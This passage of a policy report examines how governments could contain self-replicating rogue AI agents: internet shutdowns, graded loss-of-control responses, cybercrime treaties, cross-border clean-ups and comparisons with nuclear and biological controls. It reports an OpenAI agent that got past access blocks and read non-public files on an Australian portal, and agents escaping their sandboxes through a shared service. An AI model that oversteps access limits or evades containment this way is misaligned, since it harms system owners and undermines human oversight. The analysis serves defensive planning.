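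| Physical disconnection | Crews disable the main exchange points and the landing stations of undersea cables | Many countries would cooperate, and the remaining links would be of little use to the AI |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear warheads explode high above the ground, and the pulse damages electronics | The pulse would damage the right equipment, enough suitable weapons exist, the AI would suffer more than people, and no nuclear power would retaliate |
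| AI built to fight AI | Programs spread to the same machines and remove the AI or use up its computing power | They could break in and outcompete the AI, and people could keep control of them |

Withdrawing routes fails mainly on the first assumption, since most of the largest operators are probably outside the United States. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically.

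Domain names are easier to disable, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the root servers have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks keep copies of the data, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. People would then be unable to find most websites, but a program could keep using numerical addresses, so the measure might hinder people more than the AI.

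Physically disconnecting networks would reduce capacity more than it would isolate machines. There are more than 1,000 active internet exchange points and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain. Lower capacity would hinder the copying of large models most. At 1 Mbit/s, a 4.5-gigabyte model takes ten hours to copy and a 119-gigabyte model takes 11 days. Short messages used to direct lightweight copies would still get through easily.

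The electromagnetic pulse is the most destructive option and perhaps the least predictable. One nuclear explosion would produce a field above three-quarters of the maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would need to be spaced out because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one. A metal-clad building without windows can weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may well offer similar protection. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The attack could also wreck the electricity grid that people would need to fight back.

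Vermeer thinks AI built to fight a hostile AI might be more effective than the other options, but calls the idea highly speculative. One version, "digital vermin", would copy itself widely and occupy processors so that the hostile AI could not use them. Another would hunt the hostile AI and delete it. The hunter would have one advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the hostile AI would have to steal every machine. But restrictions that kept the hunter under human control might also make it too weak to win, and the hostile AI might find and exploit the hunter's off switch.

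Like Welchia, these programs would copy themselves onto machines without the owners' consent. A government that wanted the option of using them would need an exception to any ban on unauthorised copying, and some confidence that the programs would stop on command.

Shutting down the internet would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and coordinate that work without the internet. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention and advance planning with other countries matter more.

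That conclusion depends partly on the paper's scope, which excludes local measures such as network segmentation and cutting power to particular data centres. Vermeer expects these to be important parts of a wider strategy. A weight-based replicator that needs powerful processors would be most vulnerable to these measures, at least while it occupied only a few sites. The paper also assumes an exceptionally capable opponent. A weaker one might be unable to operate without domain names, but disabling them worldwide to stop it would be grossly disproportionate.

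### Acting early or acting broadly

The narrow measures become harder to use the longer providers and governments wait. Providers could isolate each of the thousand or so machines that a slow replicator infects in its first month, if they could find them. Three weeks later, when it has infected a hundred thousand machines in many countries, a government may have little left to try except a broad shutdown.

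Early action will often turn out to be unnecessary, but small mistakes cost little. If wrongly quarantining a household costs $100 in lost time and help-desk calls, 900,000 such mistakes would cost $90 million, the same as the direct cost of Egypt's shutdown. Even a brief disconnection can be dangerous for hospitals and power companies, so they need separate rules and backup connections.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a graded response along these lines. For accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, it recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic stops that operators install in advance and can reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. Against an AI that actively resists, authorities would escalate in steps:

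1. They isolate particular systems and monitor more closely.
2. They divide or shut down networks and deny the AI computing power.
3. They shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent a worse outcome.

Gruetzemacher adds that lifting any of these measures before the threat is gone restores the conditions in which it spread. A reversible measure therefore helps only if somebody uses the time to repair machines, as the customers in the Dutch-led quarantine trial mostly did. Gruetzemacher also recommends preparing food, medicine and electricity supplies for a shutdown, partly because leaders would then be more willing to order one in time.

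In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers set and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory incident reports. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system controls substantial resources before anyone detects it.

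In 2025, RAND ran an exercise four times, with about 50 participants in total, to test how officials might respond to a cyberattack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems around the world. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were still spreading.

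The best response depended on who had attacked, which was the participants' first difficulty. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If it was an AI outside anyone's control, they needed China's help to secure networks quickly. They could not easily do both, so they looked for actions that would make sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Quarantining an infected machine has the same advantage, because the provider does not need to know who wrote the software.

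An exercise like this can show what experienced people find difficult, but not whether their choices would work, and RAND wrote this scenario to be severe. In every run, participants wanted to shut down only the systems at risk, but judged the government's ability to do so to be poor. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them abroad, that make and run those systems. Some participants suggested building physical off switches into robots and other connected machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. Others worried about the switches' security and what they would mean for civil rights.

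## Enforcing limits across national borders

On May 4, 2000, a self-replicating program called ILOVEYOU began spreading by email from the Philippines. When someone opened the email's attachment, the program sent itself to everyone in that person's address book. CBS News reported estimates of up to $10 billion in damage. Investigators traced the program to Manila within days, and their main suspect was Onel de Guzman, a 24-year-old computer college dropout.

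The Philippines had no law against hacking or releasing malware. Prosecutors charged de Guzman under a law on the misuse of passwords for credit cards and bank transactions, which investigators considered the only applicable one, according to The Irish Times' *'Love bug' charges dropped*. A law covering hacking passed in June, but it could not apply to an act committed in May, and the Department of Justice dropped all charges in August. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, notes that the bill had first gone to the Philippine Congress four years earlier. De Guzman could not be extradited to the United States either, because extradition normally requires the act to be a crime in both countries. He admitted in an interview published in 2020 that he had written the program.

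Most countries now have a law that would cover the ILOVEYOU worm, but enforcing such laws across borders is still difficult. The author of a self-replicating program, the server that controls it, the infected machines and the people it harms may all be in different countries, and police can normally use their powers only in their own country. They have to ask for help abroad, and copies can spread much faster than the requests. The Palisade chain passed through four countries on three continents in less than three hours.

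### What the cybercrime treaties permit

The Council of Europe opened the Budapest Convention for signature in 2001. Its parties must make it a crime to enter computers without authorisation, to damage data or systems, and to supply tools for doing so, which closes the gap that protected de Guzman. A party can ask another to preserve electronic data before somebody deletes it, and each party must have a contact point available 24 hours a day. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of June 2, 2026. They include the United States and, since 2018, the Philippines, but not Russia or China.

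The convention lets police reach data in another party's territory without that state's permission only if the data is public or someone with the authority to disclose it consents. Russia has long objected even to access by consent. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* describes a later protocol that adds direct cooperation with service providers and faster help in emergencies.

Russia initiated the rival UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Russia wanted it to cover political offences but got a treaty on hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion,'*. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) explains that the treaty's provisions for preserving data and for contact points are similar to those in the Budapest Convention. The treaty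 has no equivalent of the consent exception, and it bars parties from exercising jurisdiction on another's territory.

The UN convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on December 4, 2026, but only three of the 40 required ratifications, those of Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Kazakhstan's parliament has also approved ratification, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to join international cooperation in combating cybercrime*. Russia's government plans to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of the year, with reservations. The United States has not signed. When the treaty opened for signature in October 2025, the State Department told The Record that it was still reviewing the text.

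Reservations to the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could limit how it applies to self-replicating software. Azerbaijan will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if somebody breached security measures to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent, and interference with data only if it caused serious harm. Many cheap devices accept commands without a password, so a replicator that entered them might not breach any security measure, and it might do little harm to each one. The Budapest Convention allows the same conditions. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, lists no formal objections by other states to the reservations.

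The main objections to the UN Cybercrime Convention have come from civil society groups and technology companies, which fear that governments will use its powers for surveillance. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that states failed in January 2026 to agree on how far such groups may take part in the treaty's meetings. Several governments already want to add a protocol with more offences, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one.

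China has proposed liability for companies that provide technical support, advertising or payment services if they knew or should have known that criminals were using them. This could cover hosting firms that ignore complaints about infected servers, but the "should have known" standard might also push ordinary hosts to monitor all their customers. Russia's draft lists the criminal use of AI among many offences. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have urged restraint and want evidence of a gap before states create new offences.

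Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is technologically neutral, so breaking into a computer with an AI agent can already be an offence under it. This applies to a criminal who tells an agent to spread. It is less clear whether it applies to a company whose agent breaks in without being told to, because both conventions cover only intentional acts. Any gap would therefore concern carelessness, but the Chinese and Russian proposals on AI are aimed at deliberate misuse.

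### Requests that take months

Under either treaty, police who need evidence from another country usually have to go through mutual legal assistance. They send a request to an authority in their own country, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against their own law and may need a court order before they can approach the company that holds the data. The committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found in 2014 that replies normally took six to 24 months. A review group appointed by President Obama had estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average.

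A replicator that doubles every three days would reach 100,000 machines in about 50 days, so even a reply that is fast by these standards would come too late for an early response. Some governments have agreed on faster procedures. The United States has agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia that let police in one country order data directly from companies in the other. An EU regulation that has applied since August 2026 gives service providers ten days to produce data, or eight hours in an emergency. This replicator would grow by about 8% in eight hours and about tenfold in ten days.

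These shortcuts only provide evidence. The records can help investigators find a controller or identify an account's owner, but handing them over does not isolate any machine. Faster access also removes some of the checks that protect people from improper requests by foreign governments, which is one reason the shortcuts apply mainly between countries that trust each other's courts.

### Warrants for computers in many places

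The United States faced the same problem on a smaller scale among its own judicial districts. A federal judge could normally authorise a search only within the judge's own district, even though a botnet might cover all 94. Since December 1, 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has let one judge approve remote searches outside the district if someone has used technical means to hide a computer's location, or if investigators are looking into malware that has damaged computers in at least five districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the computers' owners.

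The FBI used the new rule against the Kelihos botnet in April 2017, and later in the Qakbot and PlugX clean-ups. Critics objected that the rule lets the government enter crime victims' computers without asking them, on one judge's approval, and that a mistake could damage many machines at once. Without the rule, investigators would have needed a warrant in every affected district, and infected machines in any district they left out could have spread the program again.

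Rule 41 gives American judges no authority over computers abroad, but a judge who approves the search of a computer whose location is hidden cannot know which country it is in. In 2015, before the rule was amended, the FBI relied on a single warrant from Virginia to identify visitors to a hidden child abuse site by running software on more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries.

### Whether cleaning a machine abroad violates sovereignty

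International law restricts police action abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. States disagree about how this rule applies when one state sends a command over a network to delete malware on a computer in another.

| State or organisation | Stated position | What it implies for a removal command nobody asked for |
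|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Any unauthorised access by a state to systems in another state is unlawful | A violation, even if it does no damage |
| France (2019) | Unauthorised entry into French systems may violate sovereignty | Probably a violation |
| Germany (2021) | Sovereignty is a binding rule, but negligible effects do not violate it | Possibly lawful if the machines keep working |
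| United States (2020, Pentagon's chief lawyer) | A remote operation on another state's computers is not automatically a violation | Depends on the effects |
| United Kingdom (2018) | There is no specific rule on sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on coercive intervention | Probably lawful, since cleaning coerces nobody |

China also treats intrusion into systems on its territory as a violation of sovereignty. Most of these statements deal with military and intelligence operations rather than police work. Even a government that sees no general rule of sovereignty in cyberspace would usually expect foreign police to ask before searching a house, or perhaps a computer, on its territory.

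The disagreement is partly about where a clean-up takes place. Police who have taken over a control server can argue that they act only on that server, in their own country, and that infected machines abroad initiate the connection. The opposing view is that the clean-up command changes software on a computer in another state, and that this was its whole purpose. The second view seems more natural, because governments would be unlikely to accept the first argument from a foreign agency that installed spyware in the same way.

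In practice, states have tolerated some clean-ups. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that controlled Retadup, a worm found mostly in Latin America, and used it to delete the worm from about 850,000 infected machines. France published the strict position in the table within weeks of announcing that operation. The removal file that German police prepared for Emotet also reached machines in many other countries. No government appears to have publicly protested either operation. That may mean that states accept such operations, or only that none wanted to object to the removal of malware.

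The PlugX clean-up took more care to respect sovereignty. Sekoia, which controlled the worm's old server address, let each government choose whether to have machines in its territory cleaned. By the end of 2024, more than a year after Sekoia took over the address, 22 countries had expressed interest and the company had worked out a legal basis with ten. Machines in the countries that did not take part stayed infected. A worm that spread faster than PlugX would not have left time for these negotiations.

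If a government refuses consent or does not answer, another state has few legal arguments for acting anyway. It may respond to a state's wrongdoing with countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, but there may be no such wrongdoing if nobody controls the AI agent. It could also plead necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to avert it. A replicator that threatened hospitals might qualify, but one that only used up processing power on TV boxes would not. Gruetzemacher expects that containing an AI that has spread worldwide will take either coordination between states or unilateral violations of sovereignty. States could avoid that choice by consenting in advance. For example, two states could agree that either may send a removal command to machines in the other if it has tested the command and gives notice within an hour.

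### A test of cross-border notification

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicine got past access blocks on a website for Australian Medicare statistics, read non-public files and wrote to files on the system. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the agent was taking part in an internal test, and the non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and nobody has reported that it copied itself. But the breach tested how quickly a company in one country would tell another country's government about an uncontrolled agent.

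| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing earlier tests | 54 |
| September 1 | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it | 75 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
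| September 15 | Services Australia reports the breach to the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) gives the dates of the discovery and of Altman's meeting. It also reports that OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox meant for researchers who find security flaws, which further delayed the news. OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and notification checking the facts, but Albanese said the company had taken "way too long".

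Australia's own systems had not detected the breach, and Services Australia took five days to pass on the email. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* gives the date it was passed on and reports that Prime Minister Albanese's office did not hear until the following weekend. Albanese told reporters that an investigation would examine why nobody had noticed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

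A month's delay matters much more for self-replicating software than for a single intrusion. Software that doubles every three days would grow about a thousandfold in the 30 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. The agent in this case ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop it without Australia's help. If it had been running on Australian machines, only people in Australia could have disconnected them.

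Faster channels existed. Australia and the United States are both parties to the Budapest Convention, so each has a contact point available 24 hours a day. But the network connects governments, so a company can use it only through its own government. The American incident-reporting bill would require a report to the Commerce Department, which would still have to warn the country concerned. A rule could remove both delays by requiring the developer to notify the affected country's cyber security centre directly and to send a first report before the investigation was complete. It would also produce more false alarms, and companies would want protection for early reports that turned out to be wrong.

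The Australian government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether OpenAI broke the law and whether that law is adequate. Whether the company broke the law may depend on what people there intended or knew. As with ILOVEYOU 26 years earlier, investigators knew where the program had come from but were unsure whether any offence covered what it had done.

### How much damage a few havens can do

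Suppose most countries clean infected machines quickly and a few do not. Let q be the share of vulnerable machines in the countries that do not take part. An infection lasts an average of τ₁ days in the participating countries and τ₂ days in the others. If the replicator picks victims without regard to borders, a new infection falls in a non-participating country with probability q, so the reproduction number is

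R = β[(1 − q)τ₁ + qτ₂]

where β is the contact rate, 0.23 per day for the replicator that doubles every three days. If every country removed infections within two days, R would be 0.46 and the outbreak would die out. If infections last 100 days in the non-participating countries, R reaches 1 when those countries hold just 2.4% of the vulnerable machines. At 10%, it is 2.7.

The same weakness appeared in the simulations of Code Red, where a fast worm got through the 0.3% of paths between networks that the largest providers did not filter. Participating countries could respond by blocking traffic from the havens. In the model, this brings the reproduction number among their own machines back below one, but it also cuts off everybody else in the havens. Blocking works only if providers can recognise the traffic, which residential proxy networks disguise.

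A haven is less useful to a replicator that needs special hardware. One that requires data-centre GPUs, for example, cannot use a country that has few of them, so q should count only suitable machines. A botnet with a central controller needs only one tolerant hosting firm, but defenders can then focus on that firm.

The customers of McColo, a hosting company in California, included the operators of several large spam botnets. On November 11, 2008, the two companies that connected McColo to the rest of the internet cut it off after a journalist showed them evidence of abuse. They acted without a treaty or court order, and spam worldwide fell by about two-thirds. A few days later McColo regained a connection for some hours through another carrier, long enough for one botnet's operators to move their controllers to Russia. Spam returned to its earlier level within about four months.

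The episode is good evidence for small agreements, since two companies did in an afternoon what mutual legal assistance could not have done in a year. But it also shows that one carrier outside the agreement can undo part of the work. The Conficker Working Group had to persuade registries in more than 100 places for a similar reason.

An agreement among a few companies could cover many of the computers in data centres. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. If they agreed to warn each other within minutes and isolate infected rented machines within an hour, τ₁ would fall for a large share of the most powerful servers in many countries. This would require persuading fewer people than a treaty with 190 parties, and the companies already control the machines. A treaty would lower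 τ₁ only where someone acted on it.

Such an agreement would not cover TV boxes in people's homes, which depend on hundreds of national broadband providers, and Chinese cloud companies would probably not join if it were purely American. It would also let a few companies disconnect customers in other countries without a court's approval, so wrongly disconnected customers would need a quick way to appeal. Some organisations will refuse that role, as ICANN did in 2022 when Ukraine asked it to withdraw Russia's internet domains and it said it had to remain neutral. ICANN could more easily accept a narrow agreement to block addresses that a worm is using than a request to punish a country.

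### Why states cooperate and why they hold back

A worm usually harms the country it comes from along with others, so even hostile governments have a reason to cooperate. WannaCry, which the United States and its allies blamed on North Korea, infected computers at Russia's interior ministry and at Chinese universities and petrol stations. NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, caused about $10 billion in damage in 2017 and also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

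That incentive disappears if the program avoids computers in its author's country. The first version of Conficker did not install itself on machines with a Ukrainian keyboard layout, and many later criminal programs have avoided Russian-speaking countries. Police there see fewer local victims and have less reason to investigate. The United States charged the alleged operator of GameOver Zeus in 2014, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

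Cost alone may keep smaller countries from cleaning up their machines. If a worm does equal harm to every vulnerable machine, a country with 2% of them pays the full cost of cleaning them up but gets only about 2% of the benefit. Yet in the example above, a share of 2.4% was enough to keep an outbreak going everywhere. Richer countries therefore gain by paying for clean-ups elsewhere. The UN convention's chapter on technical assistance to developing countries may be more useful against worms than its list of offences.

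Powerful states have another reason for caution, because they break into computers themselves. WannaCry spread using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. An agency that depends on an unpublished flaw loses its access when the flaw is fixed, and a government with hidden programs on foreign machines would not want other governments to inspect or clean those machines. States are therefore more likely to agree to stop programs that nobody controls than to give up the techniques those programs use.

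### Working out who is responsible

The United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry and almost eight to blame Russia for NotPetya. Intelligence agencies may well have reached their conclusions sooner, but governments that waited for a public finding before acting would have been too late to contain either outbreak.

AI agents make it even harder to tell who is responsible. Knowing where a model was made does little to identify who is running it, since anyone can download an open-weight model from China and run it in Finland. The traffic may come from a hijacked machine whose owner knows nothing about it. Even the company that started an agent may not know what it is doing. OpenAI, for example, did not know what its agents were doing while they were inside Hugging Face.

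Even when the source of AI agents is known, a badly supervised test and a reconnaissance operation can look the same from outside. In an October 2026 case, a team of investigators with roots in California reported that a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent was seeking information from a map app. According to AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), Tencent replied that some agents had browsed in unintended ways during evaluations of other companies' models, and that it had found no deliberate targeting.

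Participants in the RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues ran found that the right response depends on who is responsible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

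### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's wording, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Analysts told CBS News that the summit brought no major breakthrough but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

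The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the dialogue Bessent leads with Vice Premier He Lifeng as a way for each side to notify the other of AI-related threats. Neither government has published rules for these notifications.

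Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, told The Straits Times that the value of the channel depends on how the text defines an incident and who answers at each end. Somani and colleagues had also found in 2025 that governments had no shared framework for recognising a loss of control. For self-replicating software, a workable definition of an incident would be an agent running on machines in the other country without their owners' permission. The first message would need to include the addresses of known infected machines, a way to recognise the program, and any method of stopping it. Neither side would have to accept blame or reveal much about its own models.

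A hotline has limits even when both sides use it. The United States and Russia set up a line for cyber incidents in 2013, and the Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The message arrived but did not settle the dispute. A warning about an agent that neither government controls should be easier to believe, because the sender is also at risk. However, a government could send a false warning to cover its own attack.

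Wider agreement looks distant. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, and Trump has repeatedly rejected a deliberate slowdown. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all 193 UN members met in Geneva in July 2026. Unlike the talks between Washington and Beijing, that forum includes the countries that might become havens, but its members have not agreed on a procedure for warning one another about a spreading agent.

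## How controls on other dual-use technologies compare

Governments have spent decades controlling technologies that have both civilian and harmful uses, and people who propose limits on AI often borrow from that experience. Whether a control would also work on self-replicating software depends on why it worked the first time. Six questions help to establish that:

- Does the technology need a scarce physical input?
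- Can outsiders see a violation?
- What does another copy cost?
- How many people or organisations already have it?
- Can anyone recall it after it has spread?
- Do defenders need it too?

When a technology depends on a scarce input, inspectors can count that input. If copies are easy to make and nobody can recall them, one leak can undo the whole control. If defenders need the technology, a restriction may hurt them more than it hurts attackers, who ignore the restriction.

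### Nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras, and work out how much material is unaccounted for at each site:

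opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plutonium inventory falls short of the records by much more than the measurement error, this suggests that somebody has diverted material. The check works because taking plutonium reduces the stock. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so the same check would show no shortfall.

The IAEA sets its inspection goals by the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists this as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. Some critics think these amounts are far too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal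 to divide the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg. Even the loss of a current significant quantity is hard to detect at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

IAEA safeguards have caught false declarations, as in 1992, when samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. They have been less effective at finding sites that states never declared. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in the states that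 accept it.

Inspectors can also lose track of material they have already counted. They visited Iranian sites almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, in November 2026 the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, that is more than ten significant quantities. Daily Excelsior's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that the agency does not know exactly where one enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years.

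The nuclear system is nonetheless the most thorough of those compared here, and its counting requires extensive inspection. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in a year, at over 1,400 facilities. By comparison, the Kimwolf botnet alone had two million devices. The IAEA also aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. A replicator that doubles every three days would grow a thousandfold in that time.

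### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are harder to control because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore defines them partly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. Member states declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit those plants. A state can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

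By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. As with nuclear safeguards, the problem was what members had not declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, yet international investigators concluded that its government used sarin, a nerve agent, in April 2017. Syrian forces also used chlorine, which is not on the convention's lists and which water treatment plants worldwide need.

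A definition based on purpose suits self-replicating software, since the same copying can be used to back up data or to break into computers. But purpose is harder to infer for software than for chemicals. Inspectors can often infer a chemical's purpose from its quantity, because tonnes of a nerve agent's ingredients have no household use. They can't infer what someone plans to do with an open-weight model from finding one copy on a home computer.

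### Pathogens and the laboratories that hold them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspectors. Negotiators spent more than six years on a verification system, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Compliance is hard to verify because a tiny sample of a pathogen can grow into a large stock in the same equipment that vaccine makers use.

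The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the outbreak was not enough to prove a violation to other states. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

Safety inside legitimate laboratories depends on four levels of containment. Level 1 requires little more than good hygiene, while level 4 requires sealed rooms, filtered air and either protective suits or closed cabinets. Containment can still fail at a shared service. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near the Pirbright laboratories in England, and investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the site's old drains. OpenAI's agents also got out of their sandboxes through a shared service.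 A containment level for tests of self-replicating software would have to cover every shared service.

Regulators also have to decide whether to list dangerous organisms or describe dangerous results. A list is easy to apply but misses anything new. The United States moved away from lists in July 2026, when it barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The policy covers work on any biological agent that could, for example, make it more harmful or easier to transmit, with serious consequences for society. The drawback is that institutions must now assess all their federally funded life sciences research. Regulators writing a rule on AI replication face the same choice, and a list of named models would be out of date within months.

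### Screening orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check an order before they fill it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how suppliers compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and vet the customer. The customer vetting resembles the know-your-customer checks proposed for cloud providers.

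In the United States, screening of DNA orders was largely voluntary until the White House issued a new policy on November 5, 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements, which take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify customers, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software and the suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

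The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, but two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could cover them. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that S. 3741 would have the Commerce Department require gene synthesis providers in general to screen.

The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that machines already in use are exempt, and that Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure whether NIST will get the money it needs. Gronvall's concern also applies to household devices, most of which people bought before any security rule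 took effect.

The screening software performs well. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a blinded test with known sequences, every tool identified more than 95% of the dangerous ones. Sequences that AI has redesigned are harder to recognise, because the software looks for resemblance to known threats. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* recounts that some redesigned sequences got past the tools in an early test, but a patched version caught 97%.

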